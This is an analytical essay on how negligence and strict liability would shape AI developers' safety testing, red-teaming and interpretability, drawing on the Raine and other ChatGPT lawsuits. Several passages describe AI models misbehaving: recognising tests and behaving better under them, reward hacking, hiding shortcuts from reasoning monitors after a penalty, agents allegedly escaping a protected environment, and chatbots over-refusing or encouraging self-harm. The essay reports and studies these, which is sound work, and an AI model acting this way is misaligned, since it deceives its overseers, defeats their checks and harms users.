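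That is weak evidence of how a court would rule, because a sensible defendant would avoid the plea anyway, since, as Ramakrishnan says, it would invite punitive damages. But the pattern suggests that developers would rather have jurors think about their testing than about whether they should have released the model, which suits a developer with extensive documentation. If jurors are unreliable at judging whether a model should have been released, negligence won't control releases well. The developer in the example would hold its model back only if it expected to lose in court more than three times out of four. Ramakrishnan's view may influence judges, since he is one of two reporters for the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to draft principles that courts can use.

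He also gives an argument against letting strict liability decide. Suppose that releasing the model would bring $10 million in benefits to people who don't pay the developer for them. Society would then gain $5 million from the release, but strict liability would prevent the release because the developer pays for all the harm and collects only some of the benefit. Shavell and Weil both answer that the government should subsidise activities with wide benefits and leave liability unchanged.

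Ramakrishnan doubts that a subsidy could be precise enough. For example, a developer may have to decide how its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will train the model to refuse too often, and a general grant won't change that. Strict liability rewards real safety work, but blunt refusals also reduce what the developer pays in damages, and they may be much cheaper than training a model to distinguish a worried parent from someone at risk of self-harm.

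### Research that pays off later and helps rivals

Some alignment research won't produce a usable precaution for years. Weil expects strict liability to encourage this research, and points out that nobody yet knows how to build AI systems that stay safe however capable they become. The earlier example of the $4 million method supports him, but in that example the developer could use the method immediately and had no rivals who might copy it.

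Suppose instead that there are five similar developers, and that a research programme costing $50 million has a 25% chance of success. If it succeeds, the method prevents $10 million of harm a year at each company for ten years. The programme is well worth funding, since it prevents $125 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, though, a single developer would expect to save only $25 million, so it wouldn't pay for the research alone. Delay weakens the incentive further, because to a company that wants a 20% annual return, $10 million saved five years from now is worth about $4 million today.

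The limit on what a developer can pay matters even more for research on catastrophic risks. A discovery that cut the risk of the $200 billion catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example from 0.5% to 0.1% would prevent $800 million of expected harm, but it would save the $5 billion developer only $20 million in expected liability.

Negligence usually rewards this kind of research even less, since a developer that already meets the standard of care has little or no liability left to avoid. Success might even cost the developer money, because a court could decide that due care now includes the new method. The developer could make money if its rivals had to buy the method from it, but Friedman expects alignment tools to be hard to profit from, since rivals can easily copy or reverse-engineer them after release.

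Economists who have modelled safety research on self-driving cars disagree about whether strict liability or negligence is better. De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, find that strict liability for both human drivers and manufacturers leads to more efficient investment in research than negligence. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, model a company that chooses how much to invest in safety over time, when to launch its car and what to charge, and they fit the model to the US car market. They find that using a partial form of strict liability to make cars safer in the long run reduces safety investment in the short run, while negligence encourages early investment without making cars less safe later. The two main obstacles to funding alignment research are largely absent from this case. Dawid and Muehlheusser's company is a monopolist,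 so no rival can copy its discoveries, and most car crashes are small enough for a manufacturer to pay for.

Friedman's proposal deals with both obstacles. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. In Ramakrishnan's example, they would owe $195 billion. Their combined expected cost would be $1.95 billion if the developer kept the basic regime and $195 million if it adopted the comprehensive one, so they would come out well ahead even if they paid the extra $190 million for its safety work themselves. For the same reason, each company would want its rivals to have the best alignment tools and would gain by sharing its own. Rivals' engineers would also be less likely than a jury to be persuaded by signed minutes.

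The scheme only helps if the other companies can pay. When a reader suggested spreading liability among programmers, operators and companies, Weil answered that this would raise the largest harm that could be paid for by less than a factor of ten. Friedman suggests dividing the bill by estimating each company's riskiness from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. But a company that made its models safer without changing any of these would owe the same share as before.

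Weil agrees that liability alone won't produce enough research that everyone can use, and suggests prizes, subsidies and direct government spending. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) also considers putting part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The fund could support work that no single developer would pay for, but it would receive money only after people were injured and won in court.

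## How a negligence court decides what care was due

To prove breach, a plaintiff first names a precaution the developer did not take. Expert witnesses tell the court what it would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented. The developer responds with evidence of what other companies do and records of its own procedures. After discovery, the judge can end the case by summary judgment if no reasonable jury could find the developer careless. Otherwise the parties settle or a jury decides.

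The choice of precaution affects how much the developer's records matter. Adam Raine's parents name several precautions in the *First Amended Complaint* that Edelson PC filed for them against OpenAI. They point out that ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics, and argue that OpenAI could have used the same technology to end conversations about suicide. They also say OpenAI should have kept an older rule under which the model refused to discuss self-harm, and should have spent longer testing GPT-4o, the model Adam used.

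OpenAI can't rebut the first of these with internal records, because the transcripts show whether ChatGPT ended the conversations. It could still argue that cutting off a suicidal person also does harm, but that argument is about the product. If the plaintiff says the missing precaution was more testing, the developer can reply with dates, staff hours and scores, and the two sides end up arguing about the records. The plaintiff also has to prove that longer testing would have prevented the injury. A well-advised plaintiff will therefore usually lead with the product's design.

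Jurors can't work out whether a filter would have caught a particular conversation, so each side hires experts. A plaintiff without an expert on a technical precaution will often lose before trial. The plaintiff's expert depends heavily on what the developer hands over in discovery. A list of the prompts that broke the model makes it fairly easy to say which fix the developer should have tried. If the developer kept only a report that the model passed, the expert has to argue that the developer ran the wrong test, which is harder to explain to a jury.

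### Weighing a precaution

The best-known method for deciding whether a precaution was worth taking comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. The bargee, an employee who was supposed to look after the barge, had been ashore for twenty-one hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save the barge.

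Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L. Hand put no numbers into his formula. He decided that in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic, it was fair to expect someone on board during daylight working hours. The bargee had invented a story to explain his absence, which Hand took as evidence that the bargee had no excuse.

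Suppose a company sells an AI agent that tidies up customers' databases. Each year, the agent has a 4% chance of deleting something worth $10 million. Making it ask for confirmation before each deletion would cost $200,000 and cut the chance to 1%. This would prevent $300,000 of expected harm, so leaving it out is careless. A second safeguard would cost another $200,000 and cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent only $50,000 of expected harm, so the company can reasonably do without it.

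The answer depends on the probabilities, and often only the company has tested the agent. If its tests were too easy, they might make every risk look half as large as it is. The confirmation step would then seem to prevent only $150,000 of harm, and the company could argue that it was right to omit the step. An evaluation that the model was bound to pass therefore makes the developer look conscientious and also changes the figures used to calculate what care was due.

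The company can also skew the estimate of the burden. It knows far better than the plaintiff how many customers would leave if the agent kept asking for permission, and it may overstate that number.

Jurors seldom hear the formula, and they may recoil from a company that put a price on someone's life. It has more influence on experts' arguments and on judges deciding whether a jury could reasonably find a breach.

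### Doing what everyone else does

A developer that took the same precautions as its competitors will cite that in its defence. Hand rejected this kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the captains missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. The owners argued that tug companies didn't generally supply radios, but Hand held them liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Custom is evidence of what reasonable care requires, but it seldom settles the matter except in medicine, where it has traditionally carried more weight.

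This helps a plaintiff who complains that the whole AI industry is careless. But the radio in *The T.J. Hooper* was cheap and fairly reliable, and anyone could buy one. A plaintiff would do much less well to name an alignment method that exists only in a research paper, even if it would have worked. That fits Weil's expectation that judges will look little further than established practice. The Raines' comparison with song lyrics is strong because they say OpenAI was already using the technology to protect copyright, so they don't have to persuade anyone that it exists.

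Industry custom favours paperwork when companies can see only the documents from their rivals' safety work. Developers can read each other's system cards and safety frameworks, but it is much harder for them to find out whether a rival's testers had enough time or whether anyone could have stopped the launch. The easiest way for a developer to show that it followed industry practice is therefore to produce the same kinds of document as its rivals.

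A company that relies on its procedures can also be asked whether it followed them. The Raines allege that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, and that the company dismayed employees by treating the policy as an afterthought. Courts often let jurors hear about a company's own rules without treating those rules as the legal standard. An ambitious safety policy can therefore hurt a developer that ignores it. The developer can avoid this by following the policy or by writing a vaguer one.

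### Breaking a safety law

A plaintiff can sometimes skip the argument about costs and benefits by showing that the defendant broke a safety statute. Lawyers call this negligence per se. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man drove a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required. The state's highest court held that breaking this law without an excuse was negligence in itself. Some states, including California, instead presume negligence and let the defendant try to rebut it.

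The statute must be one that was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case from 1874, a shipowner had failed to provide the pens that the law required for animals, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The pens would have saved them. The claim failed because Parliament's purpose in requiring pens was to stop the spread of disease.

This limits what an injured person can gain from a law that requires a developer to publish a safety policy. If the developer published one, it has obeyed that part of the law, whatever its model did later. If it didn't, the plaintiff has to show that the law was meant to prevent this kind of injury and that publication would have prevented it, both of which are difficult. A law that forbids the conduct itself would be much more useful to the plaintiff and would give the developer a reason to change the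 model.

Some plaintiffs are already trying to use laws that weren't written for AI. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group that has brought many of the cases against OpenAI, includes a separate negligence claim based on California's business code. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

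*Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a New York case, shows the difficulty with the licence argument. A patient became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no medical licence. The court held that the missing licence didn't prove careless treatment, because a licence would not in itself have made the chiropractor more skilful. New York's legislature later changed the rule for people who practise medicine without authorisation. But the court's reasoning is still a sensible warning that the presence or absence of an official document doesn't prove whether the work was good.

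### What the Raine family and OpenAI say about testing

The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024 but brought the launch forward to 13 May, the day before a Google event. They say the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They quote an employee as saying that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats these allegations for another plaintiff.

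If this is true, the testing resembled the evaluation described earlier whose result could not have delayed a launch. But the Raines attribute the one-week figure to press reports, and they haven't yet had to prove it. Some of their evidence also concerns a different danger, because the team they quote as calling the process "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks. Even if that team's work was badly rushed, another month might not have revealed how GPT-4o treats a suicidal teenager.

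The Raines' criticism of the type of test helps their case more. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a later model, reports GPT-4o's scores on two kinds of test. GPT-4o scored 100% on single harmful prompts in the category for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI relied almost entirely on single-prompt tests before launching GPT-4o, although it had designed the model for long conversations.

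Testers choose what goes into a test, so a score of 73.5% on test conversations doesn't mean that the model failed in a quarter of real conversations about suicide. The difference between the scores still matters for the Hand formula, because a developer that looked only at the perfect score would have concluded that a further safeguard could prevent almost no harm. If the Raines are right about how OpenAI tested the model, a week of testing long conversations might have exposed the problem, which months of the same single-prompt tests would have done little to reveal.

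OpenAI disputes the claim that its testing was poor. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company told the court GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release. The company also argued that the family's claims are barred by Section 230, a federal law that has largely shielded online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. If this defence succeeded, the quality of the testing wouldn't affect the outcome.

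The public scorecard that OpenAI cites is useful evidence that tests took place, but it can't show whether they resembled Adam's use of the product. Both sides could be telling the truth, since GPT-4o may have passed every test OpenAI gave it, and OpenAI may have left out the relevant one.

OpenAI relies on Adam's conversations as well as its tests. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claim that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and points to the suicidal thoughts he had described having for years before he used it. The Raines reply that OpenAI had instructed the model never to "change or quit the conversation", so it could mention a helpline and then carry on.

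A hundred referrals would be real safety work if they made suicide less likely. If the model followed each one with more of the harmful conversation, they were closer to documentation, like the signed minutes in Filer's cabinet. Jurors can at least read what the model said after each referral. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively and that the company gave the transcripts to the court under seal. Those transcripts are probably better evidence of how the safeguards worked than either side's claims about how long testing lasted.

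Adam died eleven months after the release, which weakens both arguments about the rushed week. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines take this as an admission that the company knew about the flaw and kept selling the product, but the phrase gives no date. If discovery shows that OpenAI knew before April 2025, the missing precaution could be a repair after launch, and thorough testing before launch would not excuse the failure to make it.

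### The other lawsuits

Courts have so far said much more about whether such cases can proceed than about what counts as careful testing. The most important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother brought the case after her 14-year-old son became attached to a chatbot and killed himself. In May 2025, the federal judge let most of the claims proceed and did not accept First Amendment protection of the chatbot's output as a reason to dismiss them, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes.

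The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, in which a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The judge therefore did not decide whether Character Technologies was careless. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle, so no jury decided what care they should have taken.

Most of the private cases against OpenAI are in California's state courts. A judge there agreed to coordinate them in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, over the objections of Adam's father and another plaintiff. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects three suits it announced in October to join them. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The plaintiffs in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them with psychosis. The claims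 include negligence, product liability and deliberately encouraging suicide. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

OpenAI has tried to stop another case before anyone examines its precautions. A woman is suing it in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If a developer wins because it owed no duty, how well it tested its model makes no difference to the outcome of that case.

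Some newer claims make publishing safety documents riskier for companies. The Lines lawsuit includes a claim for negligent undertaking, under which someone who takes on the job of protecting other people can be liable for doing it carelessly. A developer that announces a system for detecting users in crisis might then have to answer for whether the system works.

Eight state attorneys general went further and sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over its safety claims themselves. Their main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next with too little testing, and of breaking a promise to devote more computing power to safety research. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

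A company can't defend itself against such a claim with more of the same assurances. Deception law therefore gives developers a reason to avoid false statements about safety, which negligence law does only indirectly. It threatens Filer less, because every sentence of Filer's report on easy tests may be accurate. The states would have to show that the report gave consumers a misleading impression of how safe the chatbot was.

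In November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on a California statute that bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can't collect damages under it, and these plaintiffs want a court order. They allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. They also quote the companies' own warnings, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly.

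The plaintiffs mainly allege that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. This would be awkward to plead in an ordinary negligence case, because it seems to concede that only withholding the model would have prevented the harm. Here the plaintiffs give it as their reason for asking a court to step in. If a judge accepted it, a long record of tests would be a weak defence, because the plaintiffs claim that the companies can't control even the systems they have tested. But the allegation is much broader than anything the Raines need to prove, and the companies will have plenty of evidence that safety training changes how models behave.

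### When the model's behaviour is evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan proposes letting injured people reach a jury whenever a model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. They would need no further evidence of breach, so they would not first have to win an argument about testing.

Ramakrishnan borrows the idea from product liability. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the showroom, the buyer doesn't have to identify the faulty part, because brakes rarely fail that soon unless something was wrong with the car. Under his version for negligence, jurors could similarly infer that the developer had been careless, but they wouldn't have to. The proposal stops short of strict liability because the developer could still argue that it had been careful and dispute causation.

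The Raine case seems to fit. Deliberately encouraging someone to commit suicide is a crime in California, and the family alleges that ChatGPT did something very similar. If a court accepted the comparison, the family could reach a jury on breach with the transcripts alone, even without proving that OpenAI had cut its testing to a week. The epilepsy case is less clear. Bad medical advice doesn't usually resemble a crime, so the parents would probably have to argue that people can legitimately expect a chatbot not to design a dangerous medication schedule.

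A model with hundreds of millions of users will occasionally do something terrible however careful its developer was, but a careless developer's model should do so more often. If everyone injured by Mender's and Filer's chatbots could reach a jury, Filer would be on trial five times as often as Mender.

At present, a developer can use a thick file to avoid a trial if the plaintiff's expert can't find the gap in it. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, the developer could use the file only to persuade jurors who had already read what the model did. Settlements would probably rise, since the developer's lawyers could no longer count on ending the case before trial.

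Whether this would favour real work depends on whether judges or juries are better at telling it from paperwork. Suppose the judge in the earlier credulous court can't tell the difference, and clears three quarters of developers before trial whether or not they did the work. To produce that court's overall clearance rates of 80% and 90%, juries must clear 20% of the remaining developers with paperwork alone and 60% of those that also did the work.

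If every case went to those juries, paperwork alone would cost the developer $42 million in total, up from $12 million. Real work and paperwork together would cost $30 million, up from $24 million, so the real work would become worth doing. But if the judge had been ending only half of the cases, the juries would be clearing 60% of developers with paperwork alone and 80% of those with both. Sending every case to these juries would then still leave paperwork alone cheaper, at $22 million compared with $26 million for both.

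## What evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability can prove

In a lawsuit, lawyers look to safety work for evidence on four questions: whether this kind of injury was foreseeable, whether the developer knew about the danger, whether it could have taken a precaution, and whether that precaution would have prevented the injury. A test score, a list of successful attacks and a study of a model's internal workings help answer different ones of these questions, and a developer can produce any of them for show.

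All four questions matter in a negligence case. In a product liability case over a defective design, courts commonly ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided the injury, so they focus on the precaution and its effect. Under pure strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove a defect, and the court asks only whether the model caused the harm. The developer's knowledge then matters mainly for punitive damages.

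### Evaluations

An evaluation produces a rate, which jurors can follow without understanding how the model works. A developer that measured a failure rate of 1% can hardly call a failure unforeseeable, and neither can one that measured a much lower rate but has millions of users.

A model with a perfect test score can still cause a lot of harm. If a model completes 500 test conversations without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 0.6% of similar conversations. If users have a million such conversations a year, the perfect score is consistent with almost 6,000 failures. A perfect score on 5,000 conversations would lower that limit to about 600.

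This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, but the developer chooses them and decides which results to publish. Suppose a model fails 3% of the time and its developer writes five tests of fifty prompts each. Each test has about a 22% chance of a perfect score, so the developer has a 71% chance of getting at least one perfect score to publish in its system card. That score would be accurate, but a customer reading the card would not know about the other four tests. A plaintiff could learn about them by obtaining all five results in discovery.

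A developer can make its tests more convincing by setting the questions and the passing score in advance, or by letting outsiders run them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation risks. Outside testers help a jury most if the developer couldn't choose which of their findings to disclose.

A missing document doesn't prove that the work wasn't done. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document much like a system card, in apparent breach of promises to governments. Google replied that it had tested the model before release. If an injured user had sued for negligence, Google could have shown the court those tests, and the missing card would have been weak evidence of how careful it had been.

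Some models also recognise when they are being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, after which the model misbehaved more often in some tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

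Under negligence, a developer with no reason to suspect that its model behaved better in tests than in use could still argue that it took reasonable care, because it relied on a normal test. A developer that knew this would have trouble presenting the score as proof of safety. Under strict liability, an inflated score gives the developer no defence and may cost it money, because it still has to pay for the injuries the test failed to predict. Developers therefore have a reason to want accurate tests under either rule, but under negligence they also have a reason to want flattering ones.

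In a design defect case, an evaluation is most useful for comparing two versions of a model. An expert can run the same 500 conversations on the model the company sold and on a copy with an extra safeguard. The expert can also test harmless requests to measure how often the safeguard makes the model refuse needlessly. The length of the developer's testing and the size of its safety team matter much less than in a negligence case, because the dispute is about the product.

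### Red-teaming

A single successful red-team attack proves that a failure is possible, and the report of the attack proves that anyone who read it knew this. Red-teaming results are therefore strong evidence of foreseeability and knowledge, which usually help the plaintiff. The results help the developer only if the developer acted on them.

Suppose testers find forty ways to make a chatbot help someone stalk a former partner, and the developer fixes thirty-eight of them. If a stalker uses one of the other two, the victim can use the developer's own list to prove that it knew about the problem, and the developer would have to explain why it did not fix it. If the stalker uses a forty-first method nobody had found, the developer can show that it searched hard and fixed almost everything it found, which is strong evidence of care. Under strict liability, the developer would pay in both cases,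 but the thirty-eight fixes would still save it from other lawsuits.

A developer can also use the list to overstate how much it has repaired the model. It could block the exact wording of all forty attacks, run them again and report that they now fail, although a stalker who changed a few words would still succeed. A better check is to give the repaired model to testers who haven't seen the repairs. The repairs achieved very little if these testers also break the model within an hour, but a jury can see that something has changed if they need three weeks.

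Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a check on the company's red-teaming. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal that its own method for finding weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons should do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people who find ways past the safeguards. It built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. In October, it declared the goal met.

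A court could give this comparison significant weight, because Anthropic chose the measure months before it had the result, and the outsiders had a financial reason to find weaknesses. But Anthropic itself judged the comparison. And because the goal was about finding weaknesses, a plaintiff would still want to know how many the company fixed.

A developer can red-team for show without making any false statements. It can hire respected experts, give them two days with an early version of the model, put the riskiest features off limits, and then announce that experts red-teamed the model before release. A plaintiff's lawyer would have to ask what the experts were allowed to try and what the developer changed afterwards.

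Unused fixes matter in design defect cases. If engineers built a fix for one of the forty attacks and the company left it out because it slowed the chatbot down, the plaintiff has an alternative design that the developer has already shown to be feasible. The parties would then argue about whether the extra speed was worth the danger.

### Interpretability

Interpretability could help explain why a model encouraged a particular user to do something dangerous, which neither a failure rate nor a list of attacks can do. It may therefore be useful evidence of causation. It could also provide a precaution, such as a monitor that reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm.

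The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Claude Opus 4.6 turns the model's internal activity into readable text. One copy of the model receives a snapshot of the activity as a long list of numbers and writes a description of it. Another copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot.

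That training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, so it could be easy to read and still mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. An expert witness would need to do the same, because the other side would challenge the technique before a jury heard about it. Federal judges consider whether an expert's method can be tested, how often it gives wrong results and whether specialists accept it. California's courts require a new scientific technique to be generally accepted in its field.

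General acceptance may be some way off, since leading teams have recently changed their goals for interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving problems directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had aimed to understand neural networks fully and now concentrates on safety work that could bring benefits within about eighteen months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

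A developer could quote that statement against a plaintiff who says that any careful company would have relied on such a monitor. It would help less against a plaintiff who says the monitor should have been a backup, and it would hurt the defense of a developer that had cut ordinary testing because it trusted its interpretability team.

Some of these tools are becoming practical precautions. A model reward hacks when it earns credit for a task by taking a shortcut, such as tampering with the program that checks its work. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour. Goodfire built probes that detect the signal in real time, though it sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in saying that the probes work. If developers can buy a working monitor, a plaintiff can compare it with the radios in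 *The T.J. Hooper*.

The burden of running a monitor depends largely on its false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, a million conversations would produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Those false alarms would matter little if each one only made the chatbot show a helpline number, but they would be a heavy burden if an employee had to read every flagged conversation.

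Courts may seldom need interpretability to decide whether a developer was careless. Ramakrishnan notes that they judge human mistakes without understanding the neuroscience behind them. In car cases, they look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the car's overall fatality rate. He thinks they can judge AI developers in much the same way. If he is right, negligence gives developers little reason to pay for interpretability as courtroom evidence. Weil lists interpretability, along with testing and red-teaming, as work that liability would encourage. Under strict liability, though, interpretability is worth its cost to a developer only if it prevents enough injuries.

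Interpretability may still help after an accident. Lindsey says that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" or what in its surroundings drove its decisions. If an investigation showed that a hacker's hidden instructions had steered the model, the developer could argue that someone else should pay, possibly even under strict liability.

A developer doing interpretability for show might publish a polished diagram of how a model answers a harmless question. Few readers could check the diagram, and it would be unrelated to the behaviour that injures people. Better evidence of real work would be a prediction about the model's behaviour that later tests confirmed, or a change the developer made because of its researchers' findings.

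### A record that improves while the model gets worse

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. At Google, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well, which showed how misleading this record can become. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

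*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the beginning became 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less often. The affected run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model.

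Suppose a developer had measured only the model's written reasoning. It could show a negligence jury a chart of suspicious reasoning falling by 61%, and its engineers could swear in good faith that the model had improved. The developer would have produced paper compliance without intending to. To rebut the chart, the plaintiff would need the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. The chart would not be a defence under strict liability.

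Google noticed the problem by comparing what the model wrote with what it did. That comparison may become more important even if no developer repeats the mistake. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So a clean log of a model's reasoning is becoming weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

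### Proving that the missing work would have helped

A plaintiff who sues over missing safety work has to show that the work would have prevented the injury, so a developer can admit that it skipped a test and still win. Weil thinks many victims will lose because of this rule. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The victims would have to name a specific precaution that would have stopped the agent, which he says may be impossible.

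In Ramakrishnan's fuller account of Weil's argument, nobody can trace how a harmful output arose inside the model, so it may be hard to connect the output to the developer's failure to run a particular test. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would avoid this problem through a narrow form of strict liability. Victims would win by proving that the AI agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

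To win a claim based on a missing test, a plaintiff has to persuade the court that the test would have revealed the flaw, that the developer would have acted on the result, and that its action would have prevented the injury. If each step is 75% likely given the ones before, the chance that all three hold is about 42%, so a jury that took "more likely than not" literally would have to find for the developer.

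With AI models, experiments can help with two of these steps. If the developer still has the model, an expert can run the missing test on it and see whether the flaw shows up. The expert can also replay the victim's conversation many times with and without the proposed safeguard, whereas a car crash can't be repeated with the same driver. If the original model gives the harmful reply in 300 of 1,000 replays and the altered one gives it in 30, the safeguard would probably have prevented the injury.

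Replays work less well for long conversations. If the safeguard had changed the model's second reply, the user would have written something different, and the rest of the transcript would no longer apply. A replay also can't show what a person in distress would have done after a better answer.

Experiments also can't show what the developer would have done with a bad result. In his reply to Weil, Ramakrishnan argues that courts often relax the burden of proving causation when it would defeat plaintiffs who probably deserve to win. For example, someone injured by a product without a warning can hardly prove that they would have obeyed one. Many courts therefore apply a "heeding presumption", which lets the case reach a jury on fairly weak evidence.

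He also relies on *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). According to Quimbee, a naval hospital pharmacy filled a prescription that mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. She developed a rare lung disease and died during the lawsuit. Even if the drug caused the disease, the normal dose might have done so too, and prescribing the normal dose would not have been careless.

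In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that overdoses are careless because they raise the risk of harm, and harm of that kind had followed. That was enough to support a finding that the overdose caused the harm. Casebriefs summarises the rule as leaving it to the careless party to produce evidence that its conduct made no difference. Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, calls the case the "most salient and provocative" of its kind.

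The extra dose acted on Zuchowicz's body whatever anyone decided afterwards, whereas a missing test matters only if its result would have changed what the developer released. *Zuchowicz* therefore fits best when the developer carelessly released a model without a safeguard. For a missing test, the plaintiff also needs something like the heeding presumption, applied to the developer instead of the consumer, so that the court presumes the developer would have acted on the result.

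Courts would have to extend existing law to do this, but they would have good reason to, because the developer knows how it treated earlier bad results and the plaintiff usually doesn't. To rebut the presumption, the developer would have to argue that it would have released the model anyway, which could expose it to punitive damages. The presumption would also make it riskier to run a test whose result could never delay a launch. In the example above, presuming that the developer would have responded raises the plaintiff's chance from 42% to 56%.

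Ramakrishnan cites a California case that offers another route, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool with nobody watching. State law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign saying there wasn't one, and it did neither. The state's supreme court made the motel prove that its carelessness hadn't caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A missing test is similar, since it would have produced the evidence the plaintiff now lacks.

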